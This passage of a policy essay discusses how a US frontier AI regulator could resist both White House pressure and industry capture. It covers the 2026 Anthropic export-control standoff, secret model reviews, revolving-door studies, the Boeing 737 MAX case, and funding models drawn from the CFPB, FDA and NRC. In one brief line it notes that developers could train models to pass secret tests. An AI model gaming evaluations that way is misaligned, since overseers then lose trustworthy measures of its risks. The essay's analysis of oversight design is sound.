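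Earlier events made suspicion worse. In February, after Anthropic refused certain contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign entities. A federal court blocked the designation. Officials therefore could not expect people to take their motives on trust, though none of this proves that politics lay behind the June order.

The standoff ended by negotiation. On June 26 the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, according to a second report by Fortune (2026). Four days later it dropped the licence requirement for both models, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also worked with officials on a new filter to block the reported behaviour.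 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce". The quick ending fits the claim that officials wanted a specific danger fixed, but it fits equally well with a company conceding whatever it had to because each day offline was costly.

An independent AI commission would not have prevented any of this, because Lutnick used the Commerce Department's powers over exports and would still have had them. Insulating one agency does little good if another can act against the same model under a vaguer law.

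### Voluntary reviews on secret terms

Trump signed the executive order on voluntary reviews of new models ten days before Lutnick's letter. The White House had abruptly withdrawn an earlier version after technology executives gathered there for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). Axios reported that David Sacks, the president's chief AI adviser, made sure the final text avoided compulsory licensing, which he thought would let the largest laboratories capture their regulator.

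Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which officials help choose. Binary Breakaway's newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reproduces these terms. The tests and the thresholds for coverage are secret.

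In its analysis of the order, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials might use these reviews to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Developers may legally decline a review, but since June 12 they have known that the Commerce Department can restrict a model by letter, and they may reasonably suspect that refusing would make such a letter more likely. A secret threshold adds to the pressure, because no company can check whether officials treated its rivals the same way.

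Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, and foreign governments would learn which attacks the United States worries about most. These reasons apply much less to the rules on who makes a decision, how long it may take and how a company can contest it. But the White House has kept the framework secret too. Without seeing those rules, Congress and the public will find it very hard to tell a fair review from a favour or a threat.

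Some of the order's supporters want Congress to make reviews compulsory. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Miami Herald (2026) that the order's policies were "positive steps forward" but needed the force of law. Compulsory review would give the government more power over developers, but it could also limit that power, because Congress would have to specify which models need review and could set the grounds for stopping a model.

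### Who should have the last word?

The best argument for presidential control is that decisions about AI are partly about values. Someone must decide how much risk of a cyber-attack is worth accepting for better medical research, and engineers have no special right to settle that. Voters know whom to blame if the president is in charge, whereas members of a commission can blame each other. Roberts also points out that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics. Insulation often gives more influence to Congress, whose committees control the agency's budget.

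Humphrey's career supports this side. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes him as a former congressman who lost a Senate race and had close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. Humphrey called the commission a "bureaucracy gone insane". His removal protection therefore made it harder for a newly elected president to replace an opponent of regulation. A president elected on a promise to control frontier AI could face the same obstacle.

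Sotomayor answers that some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor" by those in office. An election is also a clumsy way to correct an unfair ruling about a single model, particularly if the evidence is classified. Gorsuch shares some of her worry, but he thinks Congress and the courts should respond by taking back the lawmaking and judicial powers that agencies have accumulated. He imagines a company that falls out of favour with the White House, survives one agency's investigation, and then faces a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution by a third. There are so few frontier developers that a president could easily reward or punish each of them. Wilf-Townsend expects favours to be as dangerous as punishment if a few companies become national champions.

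These arguments apply to different decisions. Elected politicians have the stronger claim to decide how much risk the country accepts and which dangers matter most, but a much weaker claim to decide whether a particular company's model meets the required standard. A law could let the president's appointees set that standard in public and require the technical staff to apply it the same way to every developer.

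### Protections that remain

Congress can still write an agency's duties into the statute. A president may dismiss the head of an agency but may not lawfully order a replacement to ignore the law. If the statute requires officials to test every covered model within 30 days, using the same published method, a developer or a court can at least see when they haven't. The statute could also block other routes for political interference, as the FRONTIER Act's clause on emergency orders would. Like any detailed statute, though, it would be rigid.

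A duty to publish, which CAISI never had, would be easier to establish and would probably give the most protection for the effort. Congress could require the regulator to publish a summary of every assessment within a fixed time and send the sensitive parts to the congressional intelligence committees. The president could still dismiss a director who reported bad news about a favoured company, but the findings would be public.

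The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree, before an agency can act. On a five-member commission with at most three members from one party, requiring four votes would give the minority a veto. But the president could dismiss the minority members, and the commission could then do nothing. The rule would stop a president from using the regulator against a disfavoured developer, but it wouldn't help if the president wanted the regulator to do nothing.

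Courts offer some protection, but it is uneven. A court blocked the supply-chain designation, and since *Loper Bright* judges no longer defer to an agency's stretched reading of its statute. Protection is weaker for export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual rulemaking procedures and grounds for judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but judges are reluctant to second-guess classified evidence, and a case can last much longer than the 18 days the licence requirement was in force. Congress could provide a fast appeal before judges with security clearances.

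Career staff are harder to replace than their leaders because civil service law protects most of them from dismissal for political reasons, but that protection has also weakened. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands of posts into a category without the usual safeguards, on the ground that they influence policy. An engineer who only runs tests should be fairly safe from reclassification, but one who recommends whether to release a model may not be.

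Congress could also employ its own experts. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office could check the executive branch's claims about a model if the law gave it access, but it could not order a developer to do anything. It would also depend on Congress's continued support. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995.

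The president cannot dismiss state regulators. The ruling concerns only federal officials, and voters in California, New York and Illinois elect the attorneys general who can take developers to court. Wilf-Townsend would add private auditors, whom a president also cannot dismiss. State officials have parties and ambitions of their own, and they can't see classified test results. But a president who wanted to stop all of them would need Congress to pass a preemption law or a court to strike down the state statutes. Democrats in the new Congress therefore have another reason to be careful about trading away state powers for a stronger federal office, which will answer to the president.

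## How does industry gain control of a regulator, and what prevents it?

A regulator that resisted pressure from the White House could still end up serving the companies it supervises. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission five years earlier. The courts had limited the commission's powers, and Olney expected it to increasingly take the "business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Writers have often cited his letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected this to happen.

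### How companies gain influence

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of how industry gains control of a regulator in 1971. A rule can matter a lot to a few companies but only a little to each member of the public. Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI developers $100 million a year each and spare 300 million people $3 a year each in expected harm. The rule would provide $900 million in benefits a year at a cost of $500 million. Even so, each developer could reasonably spend millions fighting it, while few citizens would find it worth writing a letter. Small groups also organise more easily, an idea Stigler took from Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in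 *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler was thinking largely of industries that want rules to keep competitors out. Costly safety rules can do this even when they benefit the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford the FDA's required trials more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. Carpenter and Moss think the opposite problem is now more common. In what they call corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Either could happen with frontier AI. A $50 million licence would protect the largest laboratories from newcomers, and those laboratories could ignore a testing duty if nobody were able to check compliance.

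Companies also gain influence because officials need their knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture. AI has all three. But reliance on industry information is not always capture. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* describes the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in a very complex field, even an official who cares only about the public may have to rely on information from companies, and will then tend to make decisions that suit them. The public may still be better off than it would be with a ban or no regulation.

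Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. An AI regulator's engineers would probably share universities, conferences and friends with the engineers whose work they inspect. They might assume that a new model must come out every few months, and ask only how to test it in time.

Finally, an official may favor the industry in the hope of a job there, without any secret agreement. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that officials can see whom companies have hired before. Methods that catch bribery, such as protecting whistleblowers, don't work well here because there may be no agreement to report.

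### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- an account of the public interest that others can challenge;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

A company that merely profits from a rule has not captured anybody.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having none. In the simplest version, capture is weak while a regulation's benefits exceed the sum of its ordinary costs and the loss caused by industry influence, and strong once they fall below that sum. The testing rule above has benefits of $900 million and ordinary costs of $500 million. If developers' influence caused a loss of $300 million, the public would still gain $100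 million by keeping the rule. If it caused a loss of $500 million, the public would lose $100 million, and Congress should repair, replace or repeal the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, so they object to treating deregulation as the standard cure.

Later research has cast doubt on some famous cases of regulatory capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that established broadcasters applied improper pressure to the Federal Radio Commission before it refused to expand the broadcast band in 1927, although historians often blamed them for the decision. Listeners and manufacturers had also wanted the commission to refuse.

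New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* argues that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss concede that the proof is incomplete even for their best American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which limited competition between airlines. Their standard is better suited to historians than to people designing an agency, because Congress can require officials to record their meetings without proof that any of them did someone a favour.

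### Does the hope of a job make officials lenient?

Career moves leave better records than friendships or shared assumptions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies about 1.02 million American patent applications and the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave for better-paid work at the law firms that file applications for inventors. Within each technical unit, applications reach examiners more or less at random, so friendly examiners can't pick out a firm's easy cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

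Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for other signs of job-hunting, since the examiners might just have admired those firms. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they might also have applied, and to firms near their old universities. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, a sign that the examiner had lowered the standard.

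Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

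SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher enforcers while in government. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm at the median for this specialisation, the cases of those who joined one at the 75th percentile had 28 percent higher damages, and were 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The lawyers may have been building or displaying skills that such firms pay for. On some measures, though, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many SEC alumni, where connections might matter more.

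The SEC study covers only cases that the commission had already filed, but a lawyer could help a future employer more by not bringing a case at all. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation. POGO's *Revolving Regulators* also reports that the SEC's inspector general had linked the revolving door to cases in which companies, including the bank Bear Stearns, escaped enforcement. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

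Researchers have studied moves from industry into regulators less than moves the other way. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. This evidence is thin, but it does not support treating every recruit from an AI laboratory as compromised.

Patent examiners and SEC lawyers may have behaved so differently because their work is different. A trial lawyer faces an opponent and leaves a public record, so being tough demonstrates skill. A patent examiner's leniency is much harder to see, and busy supervisors approve most decisions with little review. An AI tester who publishes a way around a model's safeguards resembles the lawyer. An official who privately decides that a developer's safety plan is adequate is more like the examiner, and probably poses the greater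 risk.

### Boeing checks its own aircraft

Some regulators hand part of their job to the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers certify many details of a design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told senators that ending the practice would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Boeing paid the salaries of the about 1,500 people in its certification unit, even though they owed the FAA an honest judgement. About 45 FAA officials oversaw them.

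Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so engineers added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development they made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn of the full change, and the agency left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to omit MCAS from the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

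*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House transportation committee, found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of safety concerns but did not pass them on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure.

The case meets part of the Carpenter–Moss test. Safe aircraft are in the public interest, and the industry had lobbied for more delegation. But Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company can deceive a regulator without having captured it. Delegation made the deception harder to detect because the FAA had too few people who knew the system well enough to notice.

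In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules for delegating FAA work to company employees but kept the practice. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and must review a company's assumptions about novel, safety-critical features before delegating work on those features. An AI law could similarly let developers run routine tests while the regulator examines new capabilities and any major change made after testing. The law would also have to require developers to report such changes.

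### How AI companies use their influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues looked for early signs of capture by interviewing 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people suspect, but they can't establish how often companies changed a policy.

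Companies have since spent much more on politics. Federal filings show that OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent a similar amount in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million.

Elections have attracted far larger sums. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate state AI rules, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then, Meta had prepared to spend $65 million on state races.

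Some of this money pays for opposing campaigns, so Stigler's picture of an industry with one interest fits AI poorly. A legislator who offends one group of companies may find support from another, but candidates who want something neither group favours will struggle to match such sums. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that hospitals, universities, lawyers and media companies would also try to sway a central AI regulator to protect their own business. It also notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors.

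### The argument over Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked Congress to regulate his own industry. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators inside laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

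David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had helped keep compulsory licensing out of the June executive order, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He had already told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He prefers to discipline companies through product liability (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). In October he objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, because it covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations. He thought some of its ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies but expected the bill to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

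People who want more regulation are suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote that the November plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

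Sacks's charge is premature by the Carpenter–Moss test, because Congress has not adopted the plan and no policy has shifted. Anthropic has a motive and is trying to influence the law, but the same is true of companies that lobby against regulation. If those companies succeeded at the public's expense, that would be corrosive capture.

A company's response to amendments is the best evidence of its purpose. By Epoch AI's count, a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover roughly six times as many models as the 10^26 in state laws. Anthropic could accept a higher threshold, or lighter duties for small companies, to show that it does not want to burden smaller rivals. If it resisted both without a good safety argument, Sacks's suspicion would look stronger. Its response to changes that hurt Anthropic itself, such as larger fines or evaluators it did not choose, would be equally informative.

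Voluntary sacrifices are weaker evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which gives competitors time to gain ground. But a company in the lead can wait with less risk, and it can change its mind. The AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

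Support from competitors is ambiguous. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September plan, so they probably don't think it would cripple their companies. They might still like a rule that protected all the leading laboratories from newcomers. Lobbying records and early drafts could show whether the companies asked for the same things in private as in public. Amodei may also be both sincere and self-interested, in which case Congress would do better to judge the proposed clauses than his motives.

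### Which protections work?

In "Insulating Agencies" (2010), law professor Rachel Barkow argued that lawyers paid too much attention to removal protection and too little to other defences against capture. Her argument matters more now that the Supreme Court has ended removal protection for most regulators. The other defences she examined included an agency's funding, limits on its employees' other jobs, its relations with other agencies and the states, and its ability to publish politically powerful information. She also saw value in public advocates who argue for interests that would otherwise go unrepresented.

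Researchers have tested limits on officials' later employment more directly than most other remedies. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) uses federal payroll data to study restrictions that apply only to officials paid above a threshold. It finds an unusual number of salaries just below the threshold, and estimates that about a third of regulators in the agencies most exposed to industry held their pay down to avoid the restrictions. The restrictions matter to officials, but officials can avoid them by accepting lower pay.

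A typical cooling-off period is also narrow. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* explains that senior SEC officials may not appear before the commission for a year after leaving, but can still advise clients behind the scenes. A complete ban on industry jobs would be stronger but could drive away recruits, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not justify one. Frontier AI has so few employers that even a one-year ban could rule out most of the relevant jobs for a specialist. A rule against handling any matter that involves a prospective employer would be less restrictive and would more directly address the behaviour found among patent examiners.

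Many American states created publicly funded consumer advocates in the 1970s and 1980s to represent households when electricity companies asked for higher prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns where such advocates existed. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Daniel Schwarcz suggesting that advocates succeed when they have a clear purpose, public legitimacy and expertise. A clear purpose would be harder for an AI advocate to have than for a utility advocate, because the public agrees less about AI risk than about wanting lower bills. An AI advocate would also need a legal right to see safety plans and test results.

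Disclosure of contacts has mostly helped outsiders measure influence. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, used Environmental Protection Agency records to study rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its draft rules, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did. It is less clear that disclosure changes what officials decide. Disclosure also depends on compliance, and POGO found former SEC employees who may have failed to file required statements about representing clients before the commission. Recording meetings is cheap, though, and would give researchers some of the evidence needed for the Carpenter–Moss test.

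The evidence that rival sources of expertise limit industry's influence comes mainly from case studies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that three American public health agencies with strong scientific staff kept more distance from industry than the federal firearms bureau did. Susan Webb Yackee found that at the Transportation Department, comments from state and local officials could counterbalance those from business. Kwak suggests using academic advisers and internal "devil's advocates". But academics may not be independent, especially in AI, where companies fund research and control access to the best models.

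Having more than one regulator can also help, because a company then has to win over each one. CAISI and AISI already do something similar when they test the same model. McCarty's work suggests a limit, because spreading scarce experts across several offices could make each office more dependent on what the company tells it. Congress could reduce that risk by letting federal and state officials share test results, so that a second office could challenge the first without repeating all its work.

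## Who should pay for the regulator?

A second office that checks the first one's tests needs money for its own engineers and computers. Whoever can cut off a regulator's funding has some influence over it, even if they never do so. An AI regulator could be funded by yearly appropriations, fees for a service such as reviewing a model, a general levy that companies pay whether or not they use a service, or money from another public body such as the central bank.

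| Source | Who gains leverage | How they could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | The appropriations committees, and a president who can veto their bills | Cut next year's budget or attach conditions to it |
| Fees for a service | The companies that use the service, and the legislators who renew the fees | Oppose renewal unless the regulator works faster or differently |
| General levy | The largest payers, and whoever sets the rate | Lobby for a lower rate, or approve only the minimum |
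| Another public body | That body, and whoever makes the request | Refuse the transfer, or never ask for it |

Appropriations keep companies' money away from the regulator and leave elected legislators in control. They also let an agency's opponents shrink it year after year without repealing its founding law. CAISI's supporters ran into a related problem in June. They wanted the bill that would put the office into law to authorise closer to $100 million a year. But a House procedural rule stops a bill from giving an agency more than the ceiling set by a separate committee, Appropriations, which for CAISI was $20 million. The supporters dropped their amendments before formally introducing them, according to two people who spoke to Transformer.

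### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. To protect the bureau from yearly budget fights, Congress had it funded by the Federal Reserve, which earns its own income, mostly from interest on bonds. The bureau's director decides how much is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a cap. The appropriations committees may not review the transfers. The cap rose from $598 million in 2013 to $785 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). The bureau asked for $729 million in 2024.

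Payday lenders argued that the arrangement broke the constitutional rule that public money may be spent only under an appropriation made by law. In 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a stated source for stated purposes, and that the 2010 law met that definition. Congress could therefore give an AI regulator a permanent income too.

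But Congress could still change the amount. In 2025 Republicans put a cut into a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to Orrick's *Congress reduces CFPB's budget request cap following passage of reconciliation bill* (2025), the parliamentarian, who judges what such a bill may contain, rejected a cap of zero, and the Senate Banking Committee then settled on a smaller cut. The final law lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. This reduced the cap for 2025 from $823 million to $446 million. An earlier version of the bill would also have limited the bureau's reserves to $12 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding*.

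A bigger threat came from the bureau's own leadership. Trump wanted the CFPB "totally eliminated", and in February 2025 he made his budget director, Russell Vought, its acting head. That November Vought obtained a legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The opinion, *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), concluded that the "combined earnings" from which the Federal Reserve pays the bureau are the Fed's profits. The Fed's costs had exceeded its revenue every year since 2022, mostly because it was paying more interest, so on this reading it had nothing to transfer. The opinion relied partly on dictionaries that define "earnings" as what remains after costs, and it noted that the bureau could still ask Congress for money. In 2024, under its previous leadership, the bureau had argued the opposite when companies it was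 suing raised the same theory.

Three federal district courts rejected the theory. In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025), Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that "combined earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve earns. She also found that refusing to ask for money would violate her earlier order to keep the bureau working. In March 2026 a California court held that the director has a duty to work out what the bureau needs and request it. Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) summarises the court's reasons, which were that Congress writes "net earnings" when it means profits and that the Justice Department's reading would have stopped and restarted the bureau's funding as the Federal Reserve's finances changed. In September an Oregon court agreed and declared that the Federal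 Reserve must pay what the director has determined to be necessary (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of New York v. Vought*).

Vought had resumed his requests in January under Jackson's order. In March he asked for $75.8 million, according to the CFPB's court notice in *State of New York v. Vought* (2026). Four quarterly requests of that size would total about $303 million, well below even the reduced cap. This fits a prediction in *What's Next For CFPB After 'Big Beautiful' Funding Cuts*, by the lawyers Mogilnicki and Bartholomew (2025), that the cut would itself have little short-run effect because the administration already planned to shrink the bureau.

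The CFPB still exists, but it does much less. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published by Congress's auditors at GAO on December 1, 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had opened one new case under its new priorities, whereas it used to open between 8 and 56 a year. Almost 40 percent of its staff left between January 2025 and July 2026. In June an appeals court blocked a plan to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the workforce (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). The bureau and its union then agreed to put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). By September Mark Paoletta had replaced Vought as acting director, and the Oregon ruling bound him too, pending any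 appeal (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*).

The funding design protected the bureau from the appropriations committees, as its founders intended. It also gave judges a clear legal duty to enforce when Vought stopped asking for money. But the law capped the bureau's funding without setting a minimum, and it left the amount to a director whom the president could dismiss at will after the Supreme Court's 2020 *Seila Law* ruling. The law also let the director act without the White House budget office's approval, but this gave little protection once the head of that office was running the bureau.

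An AI law could avoid part of this problem by setting a minimum sum and requiring that it be transferred automatically each year. A later Congress could still lower the minimum, but it would have to do so openly. Guaranteed funding also can't make an unwilling director open an investigation. And critics of the CFPB fairly object that permanent funding leaves voters fewer ways to restrain an agency they dislike. In July, Vought himself urged a House panel to further limit the bureau's funding and authority, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

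### Fees and deadlines at the FDA

In the 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers, and drug companies often waited more than two years for a decision. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge for applications and use the money to hire more staff. A company now pays more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data. In return, the agency promises to meet review targets of about ten months for most standard applications and about six for urgent ones.

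Congress's auditors reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Faster approval benefits patients as well as the industry, because good drugs arrive sooner.

The targets may also have done harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals clustered in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and 4.4 times the odds of a later severe warning on the label, compared with drugs approved at other times. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

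FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that they found no reliable difference using the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data but stood by the main finding. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications might explain some of the pattern, since reviewers take longer over them and the drugs may be riskier anyway. But the bunching of approvals before deadlines is good evidence that deadlines changed when officials made decisions.

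Fees did not necessarily cause these safety problems. Companies paid fees for the drugs approved early as well as for those approved at the last minute, so comparing the two groups can show the effect of deadlines but not of fees. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), an earlier study by Carpenter and three colleagues, found that more staff meant faster reviews whether fees or appropriations funded the staff. Congress could probably have achieved much of the same speed with tax money.

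Fees and deadlines were politically linked, though, because companies accepted the fees partly to get faster decisions. Every five years, the companies and the FDA negotiate review targets as well as money. The current fee law expires in September 2027. If Congress didn't renew it, the FDA would have to lay off many reviewers, so the agency has a strong reason to reach a deal. An AI law could avoid such negotiations by setting permanent fees and leaving any deadlines to Congress. It could also let testers extend a deadline without losing money when they find something dangerous.

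### Nuclear plants pay for their own regulator

A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer companies to charge than the FDA does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer comparison, because it oversees fewer than 100 commercial power reactors. Since 1990 Congress has required it to recover most or nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. They pay by the hour for its work on a specific application or inspection, and reactor owners also pay about $5 million a year per reactor towards general costs.

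These fees have not freed the NRC from Congress. The appropriations committees still approve its budget, and the fees mainly reimburse the Treasury. Charging the industry therefore does more to save taxpayers money than to protect the regulator from congressional control.

Having few payers is also a problem, because a regulator's costs don't fall in proportion to the number of companies. About a dozen American reactors closed between 2012 and 2022, leaving the remaining owners with larger shares of the NRC's general costs. After the industry complained, Congress capped the yearly charge per reactor in 2019 and told the NRC to limit its overhead. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors, some of which have to pay for years of review before they sell any electricity.

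The same thing could happen faster in AI. If five developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. If one of them merged with another or stopped training frontier models, the remaining four would pay $25 million each, even though the regulator might have just as much work. A fee per model would be even less stable, since a year with few releases could leave the regulator short of money just when developers were using more models internally.

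### What the money would buy

How much money an AI regulator needs depends mostly on what its engineers cost. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) uses a benchmark of about $1 million a year for a high-quality AI engineer. If all the money went on pay at that rate, CAISI's 2026 funding of $15 million would cover 15 engineers, the House bill's $20 million would cover 20, and the June draft's $100 million would cover 100.

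The real numbers would be much lower. A testing office also needs computing power, secure rooms, lawyers, managers and people to read incident reports. If these take half the budget, and taxes and benefits raise the cost of each engineer to $1.2 million, an office with $15 million would have $7.5 million for engineers, enough for six.

| Yearly budget | Engineers, if everything goes on pay | Engineers, with other costs |
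|---|---|---|
| $15 million | 15 | 6 |
| $20 million | 20 | 8 |
| $100 million | 100 | 41 |

If there are five to ten American frontier companies, six engineers would be about one per company at best. Forty-one would be four to eight per company, which might be enough to follow each one closely. On the same assumptions, CAISI could afford only four engineers once its temporary loan runs out.

Government offices can hire more people than this because they pay much less, but at those salaries they have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million, which is one reason he prefers a private body under government supervision.

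### A levy on computing

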